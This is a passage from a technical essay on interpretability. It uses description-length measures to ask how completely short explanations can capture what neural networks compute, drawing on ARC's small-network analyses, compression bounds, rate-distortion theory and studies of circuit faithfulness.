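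In four of the regions, the network is always right as long as a specific coefficient is the larger of the two. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There the two coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Because of the remaining mismatch, the network is wrong on a thin sliver of inputs. That sliver covers about 1 part in 2π × 2,048 of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

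| What the explanation checks | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in each of 2 regions | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Steps that would work for any weights, such as deducing the form of the score difference, add no surprise. ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits, because training probably had to bring the coefficients that close together. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and it again relies on a reference class, since counting 1 bit for a sign assumes that plus and minus were equally likely.

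There is also more practical evidence that ARC understands the network. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version, with every weight equal to +1 or −1, that computes x₁ − x₀ and is always right. This version is not as powerful as the network Lillicrap and Kording's test calls for, but people wrote it directly, and it works better than the trained one.

ARC describes its analysis as fairly "brute force", since it checks the regions one by one. In a much deeper network, the number of regions would grow exponentially. The surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which limits how many bits training could have supplied. Checking every region would still give the right accuracy, but it would no longer count as understanding by ARC's definition.

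This is already a concern for the network with 32 parameters. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimates are about as efficient as testing the network on random lists. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure.

### A network with 432 parameters

The third network reads ten numbers and has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for hidden units that do something recognisable. Units 2 and 4 receive almost no signal from any other hidden unit. Unit 2 approximately stores the largest number up to one step ago, or zero if all of those numbers were negative. Unit 4 stores how much the newest number exceeds that value. Three more units build on these two, including unit 6, which compares the newest number with the largest of the earlier numbers, leaving out the one just before the newest.

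ARC used these "leave-one-out" maximums to design a network by hand for the whole task. The handmade network has 22 hidden units, computes all ten maximums and gets 99% of lists right. But the trained network has only 16 hidden units, so it must work differently, at least in part. Most of the 11 units that ARC has not explained have many connections to one another, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. It also had no way to track how the small errors in its descriptions add up. ARC could therefore describe several parts of the trained network but could not use those descriptions to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy.

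ARC invited others to try, and several people posted partial results, but no public attempt has yet met the challenge. Keane, who commented on ARC's post, sorted the hidden units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and wrote that there was more to the picture than he understood. He later worked out which ReLUs are active for each arrangement of the two largest numbers, which reduces the network's remaining steps to a single linear operation per arrangement. This describes in more detail how the network reaches its answers, but it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy. In May 2026, ARC still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

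By this standard, interpretability researchers are a long way from fully understanding a language model. Any modern language model can find the second-largest of ten numbers, and it has many millions of times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not explain. But the result doesn't rule out useful partial explanations. ARC's account of units 2 and 4 is accurate, though incomplete.

### Competing with random samples

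Surprise accounting is hard to carry out, and ARC now uses a simpler test for most of its work. The test compares the error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC generally considers passing this test easier than achieving full understanding.

The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own size, that lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, so its expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N.

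ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would suggest that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to about 0.0001, because we have checked only 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. It can rise to 1 only if an explanation gives a reason why the other inputs would also produce 1.

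The first version of the principle allowed the explanation to simply state the average output. ARC closed this loophole by splitting the network's input into two parts. The method now has to estimate the average output over the second part for a randomly chosen value of the first, and the explanation is generally too short to contain a lookup table with an answer for every value.

ARC's practical aim is to estimate the probability of rare and dangerous behaviour. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

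### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the known input distribution and approximates the distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its low-order *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method ignores cumulants above a chosen order, which is a mathematical way of assuming there is no structure until someone points it out.

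Wu and colleagues prove that their best method can reach the same error as sampling about n times faster, where n is the number of units per layer, if n is large and the required error is small. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. But the method also beat sampling in experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was even greater for rare events.

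The method does worse as networks get deeper. To improve it, ARC set up a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget, using any method. In the first main phase, which began in June 2026, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to give methods based on cumulants a better chance.

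*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the basic version of the layer-by-layer approach could not get below an error about 40 times that of plain sampling, however much computation it used. Tracking third-order cumulants improved the result by a factor of 46 in networks with four layers, but only by 1.3 in networks with 32. Each layer's small error in the averages passes almost unchanged to the next, so the errors accumulate. Units close to the point where a ReLU switches on also tend to switch together, which a description of each unit by itself can't capture. One team cut the error by a factor of about 2.4 by using a layer-by-layer estimate to cancel some of the noise in its samples. The survey covers only part of the field, because most of the highest-scoring contestants published nothing.

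These networks had random weights, so the failures can't be due to something the networks had learned. The default assumption of no further structure was too inaccurate after 32 layers. This matters for surprise accounting because the default determines which facts count as surprising.

Explaining a trained network also requires finding the structure it has learned and stating it in a form that improves the estimate. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC suspects that the best way to state this structure is some form of compression. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning procedure and a list of random numbers completely determine its weights, so a short program can produce them, but only by repeating the whole training. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs,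 each longer than the one before but faster to run. He calls these ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

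## How much a short explanation must leave out

An explanation that reproduces every output of a network can't be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's learned function, so how much a shorter explanation must leave out depends on that complexity. The number of weights can be a poor guide to it, since a short program can regenerate all of AlphaZero's weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) gives a simpler case. A network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples must have a short description, because those examples, the training program and the random starting values determine every weight. Yet the weights are typically neither sparse nor of low rank, so a method that uses only the weights would miss that description.

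### Describing a network by its training

Blier and Ollivier turned this idea into a measurement in 2018. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, but only Alice has the labels. The two have agreed on a network design, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice then sends the labels as follows:

1. She sends the first few labels without any help from the network, at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, each.
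2. She and Bob each train the network on these labels and get identical weights.
3. She encodes the next batch using the network's predictions, so a label to which the network gives a high probability costs few bits.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

This is *prequential coding*. Alice never sends a weight, but Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained network. The better the network predicts labels it hasn't seen yet, the less she has to send.

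| What Alice sends | Bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| The labels, without a network | 166,000 | none |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| The weights after standard compression | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| The labels, by prequential coding | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The last figure, 45,300 bits from Blier and Ollivier, is very small, but it describes the network only if Bob already has the images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, so the whole set takes about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed, nearly three times as many as the weights.

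A language model has no such free inputs, because the text it reads is also the text it learns to predict. Qiu and colleagues trained language models with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, and the prequential code was longer than the raw weights, which take up 3.2 billion bits. The code has to let Bob recover the exact training text, including the details that the network never learns.

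One remedy is to subtract the bits that the finished network would need to encode the data. Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 3 bits each, the next 1,000 take 1 bit and the last 1,000 take half a bit, while the finished network would encode all 3,000 at 0.2 bits each. Alice sends 4,500 bits, the data account for 600 of them, and the other 3,900 are an estimate of the network's own description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a simple model is one that learns from few examples.

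The estimate is not a true upper bound. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that each of the two totals may be longer than the shortest possible code, and subtracting too large a total makes the estimate too small. If a shorter code could send the labels in 100 bits to somebody with the finished network, subtracting 600 bits would remove 500 too many.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, on average and under one condition, the estimate is a bound on the length of the weights in a code adapted to the weights the training procedure tends to produce. The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could give them by working backwards from the weights. Nobody can check this directly for a real network. The condition fails if the network has learned too little, or if it has memorised so much that the labels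 can nearly be worked out from its weights. Of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, three had learned too little and had negative estimates, which are impossible for a length.

### Sending only what the network learns

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction with *requential coding*. At each step, the network being encoded, called the student, uses random numbers to generate a numbered list of candidate training texts. A teacher network, which has trained on real data, picks one by a rule that makes its choices look like samples from the teacher. The student trains on that text, and the code records only the text's position in the list. A receiver that starts with the same student and random numbers can replay the training from the code without the teacher.

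If the student and teacher agree, the first candidate will do and the message is very short. The more they disagree, the further down the list the search has to go, and the longer the message gets. The message length for each step is about the KL divergence between their predictions, so it depends on what the student has yet to learn from the teacher and not on the details of any particular text.

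This code took fewer than 4 bits per parameter for the models with 100 million parameters. It took about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a computing budget, and the rate fell as the models grew. Larger models needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same prediction error, so counting weights can give the wrong answer about which of two networks takes more bits to describe.

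These results are upper bounds on the complexity of the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. The code length also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot, so the true complexity may be much lower. But at 1 bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters still takes 125 megabytes.

### What the theorems about zero error prove

Rao defines the general trade-off between length and error with an *explanation error function*, ε(k). For a network that computes the function f, ε(k) is the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. It never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when k equals the Kolmogorov complexity of f. In the example with 256 inputs, the Python rule shows that ε(72) is at most 3/256, if we measure length in Python and error as the share of wrong outputs.

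According to the *complexity gap theorem*, any explanation significantly simpler than the network must differ from it on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If a simpler program gave the same output on every input, it would compute the same function as the network, and that function would be simpler than we assumed. A single disagreement among trillions of inputs is enough to satisfy the theorem.

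Rao's stronger claim, about random functions from n bits to one bit, is false. He states that for nearly all of them, every explanation up to about 2ⁿ − n bits long gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. If n is 20, the function's full table has 1,048,576 entries. An explanation could store 60% of them in about 629,000 bits and answer 0 everywhere else. It would get roughly half of the remaining 40% wrong, or only about 20% of all inputs. Rao's proof compares the number of possible explanations with the chance that a given one does well, and this comparison works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

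Rao's result for smooth functions has a different weakness. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. To approximate such a function on a d-dimensional cube, Rao divides the cube into small cells and stores one value for each. With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.05, this takes 225 cells in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in ten. He concludes that explanations of models with many inputs become exponentially complex.

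The construction shows that this many cells are enough, but not that they are all needed. A function that always returns 0.5 is also Lipschitz, and one number describes it in any number of dimensions. Rao offers a matching lower limit, but it grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the constant function violates it. Some functions do need exponentially long explanations. If a function has a small bump in every cell, and each bump can independently point up or down, most choices of bumps take about one bit per cell to describe, which comes to billions of bits in ten dimensions. But these are the most irregular functions in the class, and a trained network may be much more regular.

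### Performance, faithfulness and the complexity of the world

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with how well the AI performs. They prove that

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[b|e| + 2 log₂(b|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c,

where E is an average over inputs X and correct outputs Y from the environment in which the AI works. The terms are:

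- −log₂ Q(Y | X) is the prediction loss, the number of bits needed to encode the correct output using the AI's own probabilities. A good AI has a low loss.
- e is a *completely faithful explanation* of what the AI does with the input X. From this text, a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. It has |e| characters of at most b bits each, with b = 7 for plain English characters.
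- The term with the logarithm pays for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(Y | X) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

Someone with the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to encode the correct output, Y. The explanation and the encoded output together form a two-part code for Y. This code is a program that produces Y, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program, and the inequality follows. If we append the network's activations to its output, the inequality also covers explanations of its internal steps.

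Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI in a complex environment can't perform well and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough for people to understand. Of these three goals, they would give up complete faithfulness.

The longer the output, the more explanation the inequality can require. C(Y | X) can exceed the output's length by at most a constant, because a program can contain the output and print it. If the output is "cat" or "dog", one bit is enough to specify it, and the constants dominate the inequality. If the output is a text of 1,000 characters, the inequality can require at most about 7,000 bits of explanation, or half a page.

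A complex environment doesn't always require a long explanation. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The outcome has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible predictor has a loss of 1,000 bits. "All sequences are equally likely" explains that predictor completely. The inequality requires a long explanation only if the loss is well below the complexity of the answers, which means that the AI contains information that no short program could work out from the question.

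The result becomes much stronger if we treat a whole exam as one input. If an AI gets nearly all of a million unrelated yes-or-no questions right with near certainty, its loss is close to zero. A completely faithful explanation then needs about a million bits, the same as a lookup table of the answers.

We can't tell from Rao's gap theorem or this inequality how fast the required length falls once we accept some errors. Suzuki and Wang leave the study of only partly faithful explanations for future work.

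### Allowing some error

Claude Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* deals with this question for messages. The rate is the number of bits in a description, the distortion is how far the description departs from the original, and a curve shows the lowest rate for each level of distortion. Shannon's curve is an average over everything a source might send. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define such a curve for a single object:

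r(δ) = the length of the shortest description with a distortion of at most δ.

For a network with yes-or-no outputs, the object to compress can be its full table of outputs, and the distortion can be the share of entries an explanation gets wrong. The rate-distortion curve then gives the length of the shortest explanation at each level of distortion.

We can calculate the curve for a random table with N entries. About 2^(N·H(δ)) tables differ from a given one in at most a share δ of their entries, where H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)). One explanation can therefore cover about that many of the 2ᴺ possible tables, so covering them all takes at least 2^(N(1 − H(δ))) explanations. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that little more than this number is enough. Most tables therefore need an explanation of about 1 − H(δ) bits per entry.

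| Share of outputs allowed to be wrong | Bits per input for a random table |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

The entry for 25% error shows that Rao's claim about random functions needs correcting. An explanation must be about 19% as long as the full table of outputs to get three quarters of them right, and his proof stops working just below that length.

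The network with 256 inputs has a very different curve. Its exact description takes 98 bits, and allowing three errors reduces this to 72, whereas a random table of the same size would still need about 235. The 72-bit rule remains the shortest we have until we accept errors on more than a third of the inputs, at which point "always 0" is enough.

Allowing errors can shorten an explanation only so much. We can make an inaccurate explanation exact by adding a list of its errors, so it can't be shorter than the shortest exact explanation by more than roughly the length of that list. For a language model, this limit rules out very little. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible texts of 128 tokens, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. A list of about a million such texts is as long as all the weights of a model with 67 million parameters. The limit therefore allows an explanation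 that fails on only a million of these texts to be very short.

The explanation could also be very long. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves of individual objects can take roughly every shape that the limit allows. One function might have a short description once we accept a 1% error, while another of the same complexity might need a description almost as long as the original until we accept a much larger error. We can't determine from a general theorem which of these a particular network resembles, so we have to measure it.

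Exact measurement is impossible because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but it can be approximated. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, by De Rooij and Vitányi, uses ordinary compression programs to estimate the rate-distortion curves of objects from several domains, but the search for good short descriptions was slow. Qiu and colleagues plot code length against prediction error as a model trains, which gives an upper bound on a similar curve for language models.

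*Pruning*, which sets less useful weights to zero, offers another approximation. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, use the number of remaining weights as a computable stand-in for description length. They removed a large share of the weights from image classifiers and language models with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the curve falls steeply at first, but they measured performance on the task, and a pruned network can be right as often as the original while making different mistakes.

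### Facts that do not compress

Networks that have memorised random data are the clearest case of a curve that falls slowly. Suppose a network's training data included a string of 1,000 random bits, and someone with the network can now reconstruct the string from a 100-bit message. The string has no pattern, so the other 900 bits must come from the weights.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, used this kind of reasoning to measure how much a language model can hold. They distinguished information about the model's particular training data from information about the process that generated the data. Random data has no general patterns to learn, so everything a model retains from it is memorised. They trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on larger and larger datasets until the models could hold no more, and found a limit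 of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, the language model with 67 million parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart could hold 241 million bits, or about 30 megabytes. That is equal to about 50 books of 600,000 characters each, at one byte per character. English text compresses well, so the number of books would be several times higher if they were compressed first.

The rate varies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of the United States. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), a model stores 2 bits per parameter if it sees each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit if it sees each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a version of the random-data test to another family of transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.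 Even at that rate, the 67-million-parameter model could hold 6.6 megabytes, or 11 books.

These are capacities, and they don't measure how much a model trained on ordinary text has memorised. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity and then begin to generalise, which reduces the amount they have memorised. Qiu and colleagues add that modern models typically finish training well below capacity.

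Still, facts take up enough of a model's capacity to indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats factual knowledge as incompressible and estimates models' undisclosed parameter counts from how many facts they know. It also cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters. An explanation that has to reproduce every fact a model knows must get longer as the number of facts grows, however well anyone understands the rest of the model.

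### Content to list or mechanism to explain

One reply is that an explanation only has to list facts like these, because they are content rather than mechanism. A person who knows that a telephone directory lists names alphabetically, with a number after each, can understand it without knowing any of the numbers. Lillicrap and Kording's balloons and clowns would then not prevent anyone from understanding a network, and ARC's judgment that a lookup table is sometimes good enough is consistent with this. But the reply works only if there is a way to tell content from mechanism. Otherwise, anyone could defend a poor explanation by calling whatever it leaves out content.

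Andrey Kolmogorov proposed such a test in 1974. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate the idea with observations of the planets. We can describe these using the laws of gravity, which are the meaningful part of the description, and the particular settings of the observations, which are accidental.

To separate the two, Kolmogorov describes an object by giving a set that contains it and then picking it out of the set. His *structure function* is

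h(k) = the smallest log₂ |S| among sets S that contain the object and take at most k bits to describe,

where |S| is the number of members of S, so that log₂ |S| is the number of bits needed to pick one out. As k grows, we can afford to describe smaller sets. While there is still structure to find, an extra bit spent on the set can save many bits of picking out. Once the set expresses all the structure, each extra bit saves only one. Everything that remains at that point is noise.

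For the network with 256 inputs, the object is the table of outputs.

| What the set contains | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the table |
|---|---|---|
| All tables with 256 entries | a few | 256 |
| Tables that break the majority rule on exactly three inputs | 77 | 21.4 |
| Only the network's own table | 98.4 | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second lengthens the explanation by fewer than 77 bits and reduces what it leaves out by almost 235 bits. Moving from the second to the third lengthens it by 21.4 bits and reduces what it leaves out by the same amount. If no shorter rule exists, the structure is the majority rule plus the fact that it has three exceptions, and the identity of those three inputs is noise.

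By the same test, memorised facts count as content. For a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, the set of all possible answer sheets is easy to describe, but picking out the right sheet takes a million bits. The test also works for a fact that a network uses in many places. Suppose a thousand different prompts all depend on what the network has stored as the capital of Australia. It is structure that these prompts all get the same city as their answer, because a short statement of this rules out a huge number of tables, while the fact that the city is Canberra is content. This supports the reply, since the test separates structure from content without relying on anyone's preference about what to leave out.

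However, the structure function of an output table doesn't describe mechanism in the sense that interpretability researchers care about. It treats the stored facts as a list and leaves out how the network encodes that list in its weights and finds the right entry. Those steps can be complicated even if the list has no pattern, and an explanation of the network still has to cover them.

Nobody can be sure of having separated structure from noise correctly, either. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that we can keep improving a two-part description and so approach the best set for a given k, but no procedure can determine how well our current set fits. A list that looks arbitrary may follow a rule that nobody has found. For example, the output of a good random number generator looks like noise, although a short program produces it. This is one reason some researchers prefer measures that limit the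 observer's computing time.

A great deal of structure may also remain once the facts are set aside. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls the length of the structural part *sophistication* and notes that objects with high sophistication exist, although nobody can prove that any specific object has more than a limited amount. Qiu and colleagues trained models for a single pass on five billion tokens of different kinds of data, so the models had little chance to memorise noise, and measured each model's requential code. Random strings and simple repeating strings left almost no information in the model, images left a substantial amount, and text left the most.

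Most of what a language model learns in one pass over its data is therefore unlikely to be memorised noise. But requential coding counts frequently repeated facts towards the length of the code in the same way as rules of grammar, so it can't show how much of the code would remain if somebody listed the facts separately.

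## Which errors a short explanation can afford

A rate-distortion curve based on the share of wrong outputs weights every error equally, but people who rely on an explanation usually care about some outputs much more than others. Whether the explanation reproduces "most" of a network's behaviour therefore depends on which inputs we include and how much weight we give each one.

### One exception in a million inputs

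Suppose a network controls an electronic lock. It takes a 20-bit code and returns 1 (open) if the code is right and 0 (stay locked) otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, and the rule "always return 0" matches the network on all but one of them. If we count the codes equally, the rule's fidelity is above 99.9999%. Adding the exception to the rule takes log₂ 2²⁰ = 20 bits and makes the description exact.

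Without those 20 bits, the rule is wrong about the only code that opens the lock. If the owner types the right code 95% of the time, the rule is wrong on 95% of her inputs. Random testing would probably not reveal this, because 10,000 random codes have less than a 1% chance of including the right one.

Bits count how hard an error is to state, not how much it costs. Naming the exception would take 20 bits whether the code opened a broom cupboard or a bank vault. To include the consequences, we can calculate

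expected cost = Σ p(x) · c(x),

summed over the inputs x where the explanation and the network disagree. Here p(x) is how often the input occurs and c(x) is the cost of being wrong about it. If every cost is 1, the sum is the share of wrong outputs, and fidelity is 1 minus that share. Costs don't appear in a description length at all, and frequencies can affect it in the wrong direction. In a code that gives frequent inputs short names, the owner's usual input takes less than 0.1 bits to name, so the exception that matters most to her would be the cheapest to list.

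Even for a fixed set of inputs, the result depends on how we average. This matters in research on *circuits*, which are small sets of a model's parts and connections that carry out a task. Suppose a score measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The full model scores 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 9 and −0.3. Dividing the circuit's total score by the model's gives 86%, but dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives −105%.

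*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours dividing the totals, because when the model's own score on a prompt is near zero, the division produces extreme values that don't indicate major defects in the circuit. That is reasonable for comparing circuits, but the circuit in this example gives the wrong answer on the second prompt, and a close decision may be the one somebody wants explained.

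### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

An explanation can match a network on familiar inputs and still depart from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying small transformers and comparing the results with the originals. (Dan Friedman is not the philosopher Friedman who counted laws.)

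Two-layer transformers were trained to close brackets in the right order, as in "([]{})". There were 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep in the training data. The first layer appears to compute each bracket's nesting depth. The second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

Attention relies on two lists of numbers for each token, a *query* and a *key*. A token attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

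- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most, using a technique called singular value decomposition (SVD).
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the best-matching token.

The first two methods depend on a sample of data, here 1,000 training sequences, while the third doesn't use any. Clustering and SVD gave similar results.

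| Test sequences | Original network | Reduced by SVD | All attention to one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| New patterns | Almost perfect | Differs considerably from the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% right | Poor at depths 11 and 12, where the original does well | Slightly more accurate than the original |

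Four directions were enough for the match on familiar patterns, but the failures at depths 11 and 12 occurred even with eight. Someone who compared simplifications by description length on familiar sequences alone would pick the version with four directions, because it needs almost no corrections there and extra directions would add more bits than they saved.

The simplified networks keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the original needs for new sequences. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature that varies little on familiar data may still be important on new data. The third method errs in the opposite direction, because its simplified network correctly handles some deeply nested brackets that the original gets wrong. Anyone who used it to look for the original's failures would miss those cases.

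A repeat of the SVD test used somewhat larger networks that predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for tasks that need precise copying, such as repeating an earlier word, where simplifying one attention head lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages. These networks were still small, and each test simplified only one part at a time.

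### Larger models and attempted repairs

Similar gaps appear in language models with up to eight billion parameters. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits containing only 5% of a model's connections. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than removing every connection. One task lists the contents of several boxes, then asks what is in one of them. A circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

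Altogether, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked for the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in seven pairs, neither did.

High fidelity on a mixed set of inputs can also hide that a description covers two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes, and the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found using only box questions scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of these two circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping examples by the connections each seems to use, then finding a separate circuit for each group.

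These failures matter when choosing between explanations of equal length. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new examples. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in these cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

One repair is to adapt an explanation to the new inputs. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders and transcoders lose accuracy on unfamiliar text partly because the model's activations point in different directions on such text. Their method rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 samples of activations. On prompts meant to provoke false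 statements, replacing a layer's output in GPT-2 with a transcoder's changed the prediction error by 0.047 before the repair and 0.0014 after it.

The repaired dictionary has the same entries active on the same inputs, but Lim and colleagues warn that what the entries mean may have changed. The method also needs samples of the new inputs, so it can't prepare an explanation for inputs nobody expected.

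An explanation can also leave out parts that depend on the particular examples used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete random examples and search for the circuit again, keeping a part only if it turns up in nearly every search. If each search drops each example with probability 0.9 and a part must appear in more than 95% of searches, their theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any five examples would not change the decision to keep that part.

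In image classifiers, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images and used up to 41% fewer units. The circuit for crocodiles, for example, kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds. So a shorter explanation can work better on new inputs if the parts it omits reflect accidents of the data. The guarantee covers changes to the set of examples, not the circuit's accuracy on new images.

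An explanation can also predict behaviour on new inputs without describing its cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied many networks trained on bracket sequences or on forming English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which networks would apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs, even when causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed this behaviour. Such a pattern is useful for predicting what a network will do, but would mislead someone trying to learn how the network does it.

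### Rudin's argument against approximate explanations

In medicine or criminal justice, a single mistake can be one too many, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on approximate explanations in such cases. A *black box* is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Her argument runs as follows:

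1. If an explanation matched a black box on every input, we could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. So an explanation of a black box that we still need must be wrong on some inputs.
3. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and we can't be certain which cases those are.
4. So we can't trust the explanation, and therefore we can't trust the black box either.

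The first step is fair. The majority rule with its three exceptions, for instance, could replace the network with 256 inputs, although we may still want to know how the original works. The third step is crucial. If we knew where an explanation failed, we could rely on it everywhere else. The conclusion about the black box is also too strong, because we can test a model's accuracy directly without explaining it.

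Rudin has a second argument, which would hold even if explanations had higher fidelity. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, predicts whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use it. She would call such a model a summary of predictions, not an explanation.

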